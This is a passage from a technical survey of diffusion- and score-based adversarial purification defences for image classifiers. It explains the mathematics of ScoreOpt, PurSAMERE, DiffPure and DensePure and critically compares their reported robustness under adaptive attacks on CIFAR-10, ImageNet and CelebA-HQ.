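On CIFAR-100, ADP reached 60.66% clean accuracy and 39.72% under BPDA with EOT. The long-run energy-based purifier had 51.66% and 26.10%.

### Optimising the image under a learned score

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, treated purification as a search for the most probable clean image given the attacked one. Their method, ScoreOpt, starts at the attacked image and uses gradient descent to reduce

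$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\varepsilon}\Big[\big\|D(x+\sigma\varepsilon)-x\big\|^2\Big], \qquad D(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x}+\sigma^2 s(\tilde{x})$$

where $D$ is the one-step denoising formula with the score from a pretrained diffusion model. The loss is low for an image that the denoiser can restore from noisy copies. Each step draws a noise level from a chosen range, so there is no fixed schedule from high noise to low.

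With many steps, this loss pulls the image towards the model's most probable images, and both clean and robust accuracy fall. Penalising distance from the input kept clean accuracy high, but robust accuracy dropped a lot because staying close to the attacked image also keeps the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues instead penalise the distance between the denoised versions of the current image and the input. Denoising should remove most of the perturbation before the comparison, and accuracy then levelled off as steps increased. With only a few steps, they found that the plain loss also worked well and ran faster.

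Their stronger variant applies the gradient steps to a noisy copy of the image and finishes with one application of $D$. With five steps on CIFAR-10, it had 93.44% clean accuracy, and at 8/255 it had 90.59% accuracy under BPDA with EOT and 91.80% under SPSA. For PGD with EOT and approximate gradients through the purifier, Zhang and colleagues used 20 steps and half the noise level, which gave 95.02% clean accuracy and 67.68% robust accuracy. No single system in the paper has both the 95% clean accuracy and the 90% under BPDA.

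Even the 67.68% may be too high. The attack took 20 steps, a tenth of what Lee and Kim recommend, and its gradients came from one denoising step instead of the full optimisation. Zhang and colleagues found that this shortcut and exact gradients gave almost identical attack success rates, about 51%, but they tested a purifier with a single optimisation step, where the two methods are nearly the same.

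ScoreOpt supports the idea that purification needs few steps. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues measured DiffPure's robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT as 40.03% with one denoising step, 48.83% with 20 and 47.85% with 80. ScoreOpt reached 65.43% after three optimisation steps, each of which takes about twice as long as a denoising step. Because these comparisons rest on BPDA, they are better evidence that denoising beyond 20 steps doesn't help than they are of the size of ScoreOpt's lead.

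### Saddle points and spurious zeros

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) object in *PurSAMERE* that a purifier like ADP only searches for a point where the score is zero. The score is zero at a peak of the density, but also at the bottom of a valley and at a saddle point, which is a peak in some directions and a valley in others. A network with approximation errors can also output zero where the true score is not zero.

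Suppose an image has one value, and clean values cluster around 0.25 and 0.75 with standard deviation 0.1 in each cluster. The score is zero at a point near the center of each cluster and also at 0.5, where clean images are rare. Score steps move away from 0.5 unless they start exactly there, but they are very short nearby, so a purifier with a limited number of steps may end near 0.5.

PurSAMERE minimises the expected reconstruction error:

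$$R(x;\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big\|z+\sigma s(x+\sigma z)\big\|^2\Big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big\|x-D(x+\sigma z)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. At a fixed noise level, this is ScoreOpt's loss divided by $\sigma^2$. Hoang and colleagues add an analysis of what its minimum means. For small $\sigma$ and an image with $d$ values,

$$R(x;\sigma) \approx d + \sigma^2\|s(x)\|^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla s(x)\big)$$

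The squared score is lowest where the score is zero. The trace adds up the curvature of the log-density over all directions and is lower at peaks than in valleys. In the two-cluster example, the curvature is about −100 at each peak and +525 at the midpoint, so minimising $R$ favours the peaks even though the score is zero at all three points. With thousands of directions, a low total curvature can still include a few directions that curve upwards. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their proof that the method finds a true peak needs strong assumptions about the network.

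To avoid spurious zeros, the purifier uses sharpness-aware minimisation. Before each update, it moves the image a distance of 1.5 in the direction that raises $R$ fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the image as it was before this move. This favours broad valleys of $R$ over narrow ones, which are more likely to come from errors in the network. The purified image must also stay within an ℓ2 distance of 2 to 3 from the input. An 8/255 perturbation has a length of at most 1.74, so the clean image is always within this limit.

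Hoang and colleagues fix all the random draws in advance, so the same input always gives the same output. They wanted a defence that doesn't rely on hiding its randomness, after *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that diffusion purifiers lost most of their robustness when the attacker knew the draws. They also retrain the classifier on a mixture of original and purified images, so they lose the advantage of protecting an existing classifier without changing it.

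On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PurSAMERE with a distance limit of 2 had 91.18% clean accuracy and 48.17% accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA. Raising the limit to 3 lowered clean accuracy to 85.68% and raised accuracy under attack to 69.08%. In a 200-step attack on 1,000 images, the version with the larger limit had 67.9% accuracy. It had 63.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.

Hoang and colleagues compare PurSAMERE's 69.08% with 39.16%, the best result from Liu and colleagues, and its 67.9% with 47.7% for *ADBM*. They label all four results as BPDA. But Liu and colleagues used PGD with knowledge of the random draws, and *ADBM* used PGD with the full gradient of the purifier. PurSAMERE faced only BPDA with the identity and an attack on the classifier alone, so its results come from weaker tests than the results they are compared with.

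The noise-free version of ADP, which was also deterministic, is a closer precedent. Its accuracy fell from 76.87% under BPDA to 47.6% under SPSA. Hoang and colleagues report no query-based attack, although fixed random draws make such an attack easier because two queries then differ only in the image. PurSAMERE also gives up the short runs that made score networks attractive. It goes through 232 noise levels, with two gradients at each and four noise draws per gradient, for a total of 1,856 network evaluations per image. This is more than the 1,500 steps in one of Hill and colleagues' Langevin chains.

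## How does DiffPure purify an image, step by step?

DiffPure adds a chosen amount of noise to the attacked image, then removes it on a fixed schedule before classification. Removing noise with a learned score requires knowing how much noise the image contains, which ADP could only estimate from the network's output. Nie and colleagues used diffusion models that other researchers had already trained to generate images. They acknowledge that the procedure resembles SDEdit, a 2021 method for editing pictures.

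### Adding the noise in one jump

A diffusion model has a time variable $t$ that runs from 0, where the image is untouched, to 1, where almost only noise is left. The forward process is a stochastic differential equation (SDE), a rule for how something changes over a very short time when part of the change is random:

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,x\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,dw$$

Here $x$ is the image, $dt$ is a very short time, and $dw$ is Gaussian noise with variance $dt$ in every colour value. The first term shrinks the image towards zero and the second adds noise. The noise schedule $\beta(t)$ sets how fast both happen.

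These two effects are simple enough to add up exactly. The purifier therefore doesn't simulate the forward process and jumps straight to the chosen time $t^*$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

In this formula, $x_a$ is the attacked image and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every colour value. As $t^*$ grows, $\alpha(t^*)$ falls from 1 towards 0, so the formula keeps less of the image and adds more noise.

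### Removing it in small random steps

The reverse process starts from $x(t^*)$ and runs back to $t = 0$:

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x + 2s_\theta(x,t)\big]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}$$

Time now runs backwards, so $dt$ is negative. The network's output $s_\theta(x,t)$ estimates the score of images that the forward process has taken to time $t$, and $d\bar{w}$ is fresh noise, independent of $\varepsilon$. No exact solution exists when the score comes from a neural network, so the purifier takes short steps of length $\Delta$ and treats the coefficients as constant during each one:

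$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\Delta\big[x_t + 2s_\theta(x_t,t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Each step undoes a little of the shrinking, moves the image in the direction of the score, and adds some new noise. The network learned the score by denoising, as ADP's did, but it also receives $t$ as an input, which tells it how noisy the image should be.

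Adding noise during denoising makes the result a random draw from the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, provided the score is accurate. The one-step denoising formula instead returns the average of those images, which is usually blurred.

### A CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1

Against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues use $t^* = 0.1$. Their network comes from the code for *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), where $\beta(t)$ rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 20. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022), that work represents colour values on a scale from −1 to 1. The integral of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1 is 0.1095, so $\alpha(0.1)$ is about 0.896, and the jump becomes

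$$x(0.1) = 0.947\,x_a + 0.322\,\varepsilon$$

This scale is twice as wide as the usual one, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or 0.063. The jump shrinks it to at most 0.059 in any colour value. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.322, more than five times as large. In ADP, the noise was about eight times as large as the perturbation.

With a step size of 0.001, the reverse process takes 100 steps, each with one call to the network. The first step multiplies every colour value by 1.001 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.046. The score typically moves a value by only about 0.006, but as in a Langevin chain, these moves add up over many steps while the noise partly cancels out. The noise also shrinks as the schedule slows down. In the last few steps, its standard deviation is about 0.011 per step, and the score moves values by about as much.

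In the earlier example of an image with one value, clean values have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 on the wider scale, and the attacker has moved the value from 0 to 0.06. If the jump adds noise of +0.30, the noisy value is 0.357, compared with 0.300 without the attack. With the exact score, the reverse process ends on average at 27% of the noisy value, which is 0.097 with the attack and 0.081 without it. On the original scale these averages are 0.548 and 0.541, so purification has reduced the effect of the perturbation from 0.03 to less than 0.008.

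The random steps give the final value a standard deviation of 0.086 around either average, about 11 times the remaining effect. That effect can still matter in a real image, because an attacker can line up thousands of small remainders in the direction that most affects the classifier, while the random part points in no particular direction. Nie and colleagues use two theorems and a series of tests to examine whether noise should wash out a perturbation in general and how much noise is best.

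### Computing gradients with constant memory

An adaptive attack on DiffPure needs the gradient of the classifier's loss through all 100 steps. Ordinary backpropagation would have to store the image and the network's intermediate results at each step.

The adjoint method recomputes the images instead of storing them. *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2020) extended it from ordinary to stochastic differential equations, and Nie and colleagues applied this version to DiffPure. The method starts at the purified image and retraces the reverse process back towards $x(t^*)$, subtracting the noise that the purifier added. At the same time, it updates the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image, $a_t = \partial L/\partial x_t$.

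To see one step of this, write $g(x,t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)[x + 2s_\theta(x,t)]$ for the part of the purifier's step that isn't random. The adjoint method then computes

$$x_t \approx x_{t-\Delta} - \Delta\, g - \sqrt{\beta\Delta}\;z, \qquad a_t \approx a_{t-\Delta} + \Delta\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} a_{t-\Delta}$$

The first formula recovers the earlier image, and the second computes the gradient with respect to it. The noise doesn't appear in the second formula because its size doesn't depend on the image. At $t^*$, multiplying the gradient by $\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}$, which is 0.947 in the CIFAR-10 case, gives the gradient with respect to the attacked image.

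At any moment, the computer holds only one image, its gradient and the intermediate values for a single step. It doesn't have to store the noise, because the algorithm of Li and colleagues can reconstruct any part of it from one random seed. The method saves memory but takes longer. For $L$ steps, Li and colleagues give a running time proportional to $L$ for backpropagation and to $L\log L$ for their method.

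The retracing can be inexact because the purifier computed $g$ at the start of each step, while the adjoint method has only the image from the end of the step and computes $g$ there. If the score changes sharply between the two, the recovered image is slightly wrong, and so is the gradient.

Nie and colleagues checked the method on images with a single Gaussian value, where a formula gives the exact gradient. The gradient error fell steadily as the steps got smaller. This is a very easy test, because the score of a Gaussian is linear, while a trained network's score is a complicated function of thousands of values. They also report that using a step size of 0.0001 hardly changed DiffPure's robust accuracy. That makes a coarse step size a less likely source of error, but it doesn't show that the gradients were accurate enough for a strong attack.

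### Three ways to sample from the same model

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with two other ways of using the same network to clean an attacked image. They tested all three on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at 8/255 and gradients from the adjoint method.

| Sampler | Noise before denoising | Noise during sampling | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse SDE (DiffPure) | Yes | Yes | 89.02% | 70.64% |
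| Deterministic ODE | Yes | No | 90.79% | 39.86% |
| Langevin sampling | No | Yes | 87.36% | 38.54% |

The deterministic sampler solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE):

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x + s_\theta(x,t)\big]dt$$

The probability flow ODE has no noise term and gives the score half as much weight as the reverse SDE does. If the score is exact and the starting point is drawn at random from the right distribution, the ODE's images have the same distribution as the SDE's at every time $t$. A single ODE path is still very different from an SDE path, because it is completely determined by $x(t^*)$.

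The Langevin sampler starts at the attacked image and uses the network's score at $t = 0$ throughout. It can also pull the image back towards the input. Nie and colleagues tried 96 combinations of settings, and the sampler did best when this pull was almost zero. With the best settings, the noise would add up to a standard deviation of about 0.32 if nothing removed it. DiffPure adds almost exactly this amount in its jump, so less noise can't explain the sampler's lower robust accuracy.

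Nie and colleagues suggest that the Langevin sampler does badly because it uses the score at $t = 0$, which describes only clean images. This score may point in a poor direction once an image contains noise or a perturbation, whereas DiffPure uses a score for each noise level. The result is for Langevin sampling with a diffusion model's score, and it is weaker evidence about Hill and colleagues' purifier because they trained their energy network specifically for long runs.

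Nie and colleagues attribute the ODE's result to its lack of randomness. A deterministic path gives an adaptive attacker a steadier target, and research on randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an input, had already connected random noise with robustness. To test the idea further, they drew $t^*$ at random for each run. Drawing it from within 0.015 of 0.1 gave 72.14% robust accuracy, and from within 0.025 gave 69.21%. The results varied by 1.45 and 2.74 points between runs, so neither is clearly different from the 70.64% with a fixed $t^*$. In the published conference version, they conclude that more randomness doesn't always improve robustness.

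Liu and colleagues object that the comparison does not isolate the role of randomness, since the forward noise is random with either sampler. In their own tests, a random sampler lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew both the forward and the reverse noise, while a deterministic sampler did so when the attacker knew the forward noise alone. A defence with a deterministic reverse process is therefore still random, and its forward noise alone makes an attack considerably harder.

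Part of the 31-point gap may also come from the attack. AutoAttack may have had better gradients against the ODE than against DiffPure, because the adjoint method has no noise to subtract when it retraces the ODE's path. Lee and Kim later took gradients directly through a shortened version of DiffPure's process and measured 46.84% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT, compared with 74.38% under the same attack with adjoint gradients. The lower figure is only 7 points above the ODE's result, although the attacks differ too much for an exact comparison.

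### The results published in 2022

Before DiffPure, researchers mostly tested purifiers with BPDA or attacks that don't use gradients, while those working on adversarial training used AutoAttack. The adjoint method let Nie and colleagues compare both kinds of defence under AutoAttack. They averaged gradients over 20 random runs. AutoAttack's standard version was sometimes stronger than its version for random defences, so they ran both and reported the lower accuracy, as they explain with their code.

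The table compares DiffPure, used with an ordinary classifier, to the most robust adversarially trained network of the same architecture trained without additional data. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. ResNet-50 and the WideResNets are convolutional networks, and DeiT-S is a vision transformer. Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$ for the first two rows, 0.075 for the ℓ2 attacks and 0.15 for ImageNet.

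| Dataset and budget | Classifier | DiffPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% / 70.64% | 87.50% / 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.07% / 71.29% | 88.74% / 66.60% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% / 78.58% | 91.79% / 78.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.68% / 80.60% | 92.41% / 80.86% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79% / 40.93% | 64.02% / 37.89% |
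| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% / 44.39% | 68.46% / 39.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.63% / 43.18% | 66.50% / 35.50% |

DiffPure beats adversarial training by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks and by 3 to 8 on ImageNet, but the two are level under ℓ2 attacks. With additional training data, the best ℓ∞ rival reached 68.56%, still below DiffPure, and the best ℓ2 rival reached 81.44%, slightly above it. The two CIFAR-10 rivals under ℓ∞ attacks came from Gowal and colleagues, who had trained them with extra images from generative models and found that diffusion models supplied the most useful ones. Diffusion models were therefore already helping adversarial training when Nie and colleagues used them for purification.

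The robust accuracies are for a fixed random sample of 512 test images, while the clean accuracies are for whole test sets. With so few images, the 3-point lead on ResNet-50 is weak evidence, particularly because DiffPure's result varied by 1.96 points between runs. Nie and colleagues ran nearly all the competing methods on the same sample, which makes the comparison fairer. However, they copied the robust accuracy for DeiT-S from the original paper.

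The sample also seems slightly easy under ℓ∞ attacks. Of the 11 networks adversarially trained for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 10 scored higher on it than on the full test set, and the average gain across all 11 was 1.2 points. All four re-tested ImageNet networks also scored higher. DiffPure's 70.64% is probably a little high for the same reason, so comparing it with a rival's score on the full test set would overstate DiffPure's lead.

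Nie and colleagues also checked for signs that their gradients were failing. Attacked images that reduced the bare CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0% left the whole system at 89.58%, about its clean accuracy. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that searches at random without gradients, left DiffPure with 85.42% accuracy, well above the 70.64% under the full AutoAttack. They take this as evidence that the defence doesn't rely on hiding its gradients. It does show that the gradients contain useful information, but random search is also less effective when the defence returns different outputs for the same query, as SPSA was against ADP. The test therefore didn't rule out a stronger gradient-based attack, and Lee and Kim measured 46.84% accuracy under one. The ℓ2 accuracy held up much better in their tests, at 79.45% under PGD with EOT.

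Nie and colleagues used BPDA with EOT to compare DiffPure with earlier purifiers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure had 81.40% robust accuracy, compared with 70.01% for ADP and 54.90% for the long-run energy-based model. AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 70.64%, so BPDA had overestimated its robustness by at least 10.76 points.

BPDA with EOT was also the only adaptive attack in the DiffPure paper's tests on CelebA-HQ, a dataset of high-quality face photographs. The classifier answers a yes-or-no question about each face, and the attacker may change every colour value by up to 16/255. The purifiers compared with DiffPure encode the attacked photograph in the internal representation of a generative model and then reconstruct it. One uses NVAE, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images. The others use StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, and find the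 representation with an encoder, optimisation, or both.

| Purifier | Eyeglasses | Smiling |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 99.43% / 0.00% | 93.55% / 0.00% |
| StyleGAN2, optimisation | 97.76% / 10.80% | 93.49% / 3.41% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder and optimisation | 99.37% / 26.37% | 93.68% / 0.78% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder only | 93.95% / 75.00% | 90.55% / 40.40% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.4 | 93.87% / 89.47% | 89.78% / 55.73% |
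| DiffPure, t* = 0.5 | 93.77% / 90.63% | 87.62% / 59.12% |

The purifiers that best preserve clean accuracy have the lowest robust accuracy, probably because a faithful reconstruction also reproduces the perturbation. DiffPure changes the photographs much more. If the CelebA-HQ model uses the same noise schedule as the CIFAR-10 model, diffusing to $t^* = 0.5$ reduces the image's contrast to 28% of the original and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.96. Eyeglasses evidently remain recognizable after this in most photographs. A smile depends on finer details, and its robust accuracy of 59.12% is only 9 points above the 50% that random guessing would achieve under any attack.

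## Why should added noise wash out a perturbation, and does it?

DiffPure is based on the idea that noise smooths out small local structures in an image, including adversarial perturbations. Nie and colleagues support this idea with two theorems. Both are correct under their assumptions, but neither shows that DiffPure adds enough noise to erase a perturbation. Later experiments suggest that much of the defense's effect comes from other parts of the process.

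### Noise brings clean and attacked images closer together

Let $p$ be the distribution of clean images and $q$ the distribution of attacked ones. After the forward process has run to time $t$, they become $p_t$ and $q_t$. The first theorem concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

$$D(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = \int p_t(x)\,\log\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}\,dx$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Nie and colleagues prove that the divergence falls throughout the forward process unless the two distributions are already identical.

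The proof starts from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the forward process changes a density:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t} = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\nabla\cdot\big(x\,p_t + \nabla p_t\big)$$

The term $x\,p_t$ comes from shrinking the image and $\nabla p_t$ from adding noise. The same equation holds for $q_t$. Nie and colleagues differentiate the divergence with respect to time, substitute both equations and integrate by parts, assuming that the densities are smooth and fall off quickly. The shrinking terms cancel because they are the same for both distributions, which leaves

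$$\frac{d}{dt}D(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\int p_t(x)\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\big\|^2\,dx$$

The integral is the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the two scores. It can't be negative, so the KL divergence can't rise.

Denoising doesn't undo this. By the data-processing inequality, running the same reverse process on both sets of images can't increase the divergence between them.

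The proof holds for any two distributions, whether or not $q$ contains attacked images, so noise also brings the distribution of cat pictures closer to that of dog pictures. Nie and colleagues conclude that the divergence becomes as small as we like at some timestep, which is true because every image eventually turns into almost pure noise. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the image's class is still recognisable at that point. It also gives no usable rate at which the divergence shrinks, since the Fisher divergence depends on two unknown distributions. Because the theorem describes whole distributions, it can hold even when the classifier still gets a particular attacked image wrong.

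### How much of one perturbation survives the noise

DiffPure's settings allow a rough check for a single image. The figures below are calculated from those settings, and Nie and colleagues do not report them.

On CIFAR-10, with colour values from −1 to 1, a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 of the colour range has an ℓ2 length of about 3.48. At $t^* = 0.1$, the forward process multiplies the perturbation by 0.947 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.322. The noised clean and attacked images then follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread and centres 3.29 apart, or 10.2 noise standard deviations. The KL divergence between these distributions is half the square of 10.2, or about 52 nats.

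Someone who knew the clean image and the perturbation could therefore tell whether a single noised image came from the clean or the attacked version, with less than one error in a million tries. This is possible even though the noise in each colour value is more than five times as large as the perturbation. The perturbation shifts each of the 3,072 values by about 0.18 standard deviations, and these small shifts add up along the direction of the perturbation, while the noise is random in every direction.

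The forward process would have to run to about $t^* = 0.5$ to bring the centres within one standard deviation of each other, and by then only 28% of the image's contrast would be left. The centres are much closer for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. At the timestep of 0.075 that Nie and colleagues use for those attacks, they are 3.9 standard deviations apart and the divergence is 7.6 nats. This fits Lee and Kim's finding that DiffPure's ℓ2 results held up far better than its ℓ∞ results, although a shorter perturbation is also easier to resist for other reasons.

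The noise at $t^* = 0.1$ therefore hides a full-sized ℓ∞ perturbation in individual pixels but doesn't erase it. If DiffPure does protect against such a perturbation, the denoiser or the randomness must provide part of the protection.

### A bound on how far purification moves an image

The second theorem limits the distance between the clean image $x$ and the purified image $\hat{x}(0)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

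$$\|\hat{x}(0)-x\| \;\le\; \|x_a-x\| + C_\delta\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha(t^*)}{\alpha(t^*)}} + \frac{C_s}{2}\log\frac{1}{\alpha(t^*)}$$

Here $x_a$ is the attacked image, so the first term is the length of the perturbation. As in the forward process, $\alpha(t^*)$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows, and $C_s$ is twice an assumed upper limit on the length of the score. The constant $C_\delta$ depends on the number of colour values $d$:

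$$C_\delta = \sqrt{2d + 4\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)} + 4\log(1/\delta)}$$

For CIFAR-10 at $t^* = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $C_\delta$ is about 80.9. The term containing it is about 27.5, while the perturbation contributes at most 3.48. The last term only adds to the total.

The bound is so loose because the proof adds the size of the noise to the size of the score's effect, when the two should largely cancel. Nie and colleagues first solve the reverse process without the score. The shrinking then cancels out, the perturbation returns to its full length, and the noise from both the forward and the reverse process stays in the image. They then add the largest distance that the score could move the image, even though in reality the score removes most of the noise.

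Every term that depends on $t^*$ grows with it, so the bound is smallest at $t^* = 0$, when the attacked image goes to the classifier unchanged. Nie and colleagues use the theorem to argue against adding too much noise. It supports that argument because it describes how content can be lost, but it gives no reason to add any noise at all.

Distance from the clean image is also a poor measure of success, because purification evidently protects the classifier without bringing the image closer to the original. Yuezhang and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD and found that purification increased their average ℓ2 distance to the clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64, with colour values from 0 to 1. A measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The same thing happened with other attacks, on ImageNet, and with a deterministic sampler.

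They also compared the set of purified attacked images with the set of clean images using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of features that a neural network extracts. Purification reduced this distance, as we would expect from the first theorem. But across samplers and timesteps, a smaller distance didn't reliably go with higher robustness. This suggests that matching the distributions is not enough to explain the defence, though it doesn't refute the theorem, because the distance is only a crude substitute for the KL divergence.

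### Weighing the image against the training data

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, look at the denoiser instead. Suppose the reverse process starts from the attacked image $x_a$, scaled by $\sqrt{\alpha(t)}$ but without added noise, as though $x_a$ were itself a noisy photograph. If the score is exact, Bayes' rule gives the density of the purified image:

$$P(\hat{x}_0 = x \mid x_a) \;\propto\; p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_a\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right), \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{1-\alpha(t)}{\alpha(t)}$$

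A likely output must be both probable as a clean image and close to the input. The timestep sets the balance between the two. A larger $\sigma_t$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the input, so the output depends more on what the purifier learned in training.

To find out when this gives the right label, Xiao and colleagues replace the random output with the single most probable one. The clean image $x_0$ beats a rival image $x_0'$ with another label if

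$$(x_a-x_0)^\top(x_0'-x_0) \;<\; \sigma_t^2\log\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x_0')} + \frac{\|x_0'-x_0\|^2}{2}$$

If both images are equally probable, the condition only requires the attacked image to be closer to the clean image than to the rival. If the clean image is more probable, the attacker has to move the input further.

The most dangerous rival is the attacked image itself, which was designed to be misclassified. With $x_0' = x_a$, the clean image's log-probability under the learned distribution must exceed the attacked image's by more than $\|x_a-x_0\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$. For a full 8/255 perturbation at $t^* = 0.1$, this threshold is the same 52 nats found earlier for the evidence of the attack that survives the noise. The noise DiffPure adds before denoising makes the threshold vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 10 nats.

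The required advantage of 52 nats amounts to only 0.017 nats per colour value. If clean images follow a bell curve along the direction of the perturbation, with the original at its centre, the advantage is large enough whenever their standard deviation in that direction is below $\sigma_t$, which is 0.34 here. As with the one-step denoising formula, perturbations should therefore disappear along directions in which natural images hardly vary, but those that resemble ordinary variation can survive.

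The purifier also doesn't have to recover the original image. Xiao and colleagues show that the attacked images it handles correctly form a union of regions, one around each clean image with the right label. An attacked image of a ship can become an image of a different ship and still get the right label. This helps explain why purified images can be so far from their originals.

The analysis has two weak points. It assumes an exact score, although Xiao and colleagues also bound the error from an approximate one. Its condition also has to hold for every image with a different label, including natural-looking images close to $x_0$ that the classifier gets wrong. Nobody knows the true density of images well enough to check this for a real photograph.

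### Does the randomness do most of the work?

Liu and colleagues argue that DiffPure works mainly because the attacker can't predict its random draws. Their main evidence is the test mentioned earlier, in which the random sampler lost most of its robustness once the attacker knew both the forward and reverse noise. Yuezhang and Wei give the remaining robust accuracy as 16.8%. If the forward noise were enough to wash out the perturbation, knowing the draws shouldn't have helped the attacker so much.

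Averaging over random runs recovers only part of this advantage. Liu and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, first using the gradient from one run at each step, then the gradient averaged over ten. The table also includes their versions of DiffPure with two smaller diffusion samplers, DDPM, which adds noise in the reverse process, and DDIM, which does not.

| System | Clean accuracy | One run per step | Ten runs per step |
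|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.26% | 69.04% | 55.96% |
| DDPM version | 85.94% | 60.25% | 47.27% |
| DDIM version | 88.38% | 54.59% | 42.19% |

They then traced how the classifier's loss changed along each attack's path, using 128 images. When the attacker knew the draws, the loss rose steeply. With EOT it rose only moderately, because the average direction over many runs can differ from the best direction for any one run. By contrast, an adversarially trained network's loss stays fairly flat in every direction. In the abstract of the conference version, Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability of these purifiers to remove perturbations "can be weak".

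Liu and colleagues assume an unusually well-informed attacker, which they note is realistic if someone can learn the seed of the purifier's random number generator. An operator can prevent that by keeping the seed secret and drawing fresh noise every time. The attacker then needs one perturbation that works for most draws. The randomness gives real protection if no such perturbation exists, but if one exists and is just hard to find, the protection will last only until someone builds a better attack.

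Yuezhang and Wei tested how well attacks transfer from one set of draws to another. On CIFAR-10, perturbations optimised for one set left 77.4% accuracy under a different set, compared with about 86% on clean images, so an attacker who plans for the wrong draws achieves little. Perturbations optimised for separate sets had an average correlation of only 0.08. The test doesn't show whether one perturbation could work for most draws, because they didn't search for one.

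### What remains when the noise is fixed

Yuezhang and Wei fixed the random seeds for both the attack and the test, which makes the purifier a deterministic function, so any remaining robustness can't come from unpredictable draws. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and $t^* = 0.1$, robust accuracy under PGD was 23.7%. With fresh draws, it was 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Since an undefended classifier has almost no accuracy under such an attack, the purifier adds about 24 percentage points.

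On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under BPDA was 29.5% with fixed noise, 63.7% with fresh noise, and 59.0% with fresh noise and EOT. Yuezhang and Wei couldn't compute full gradients for the ImageNet model. BPDA is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers, so even the 29.5% probably overstates robustness.

To explain the remaining robustness, they studied what the purifier does to small differences between images. For random changes within the attacker's limits, images started at an average distance of 1.00 from their centre. With fresh noise for each image, purification spread them out to 3.28. With the same noise for all of them, it pulled them together to 0.24. The noise moves the whole group to a new place, but within the group the purifier compresses differences. They define the compression rate as

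$$\frac{\|f_\xi(x)-f_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|x-x_0\|}$$

where $f_\xi$ is the purifier with its random draws fixed at $\xi$. A rate of 0.23 means that purification leaves 23% of the original difference. If the purifier shrinks every perturbation, the classifier faces an attack with a smaller budget. The bare classifier's accuracy under weaker attacks did follow a similar curve, although the two curves didn't match exactly.

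The next table shows how compression and robustness change with the timestep on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the compression rate for random changes, then robust accuracy under PGD with fixed noise. The reverse-only sampler runs the reverse process on the attacked image without first adding noise.

| Timestep t* | DDPM | Reverse-only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.552 / 0.1% | 0.461 / 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.299 / 8.6% | 0.248 / 18.5% |
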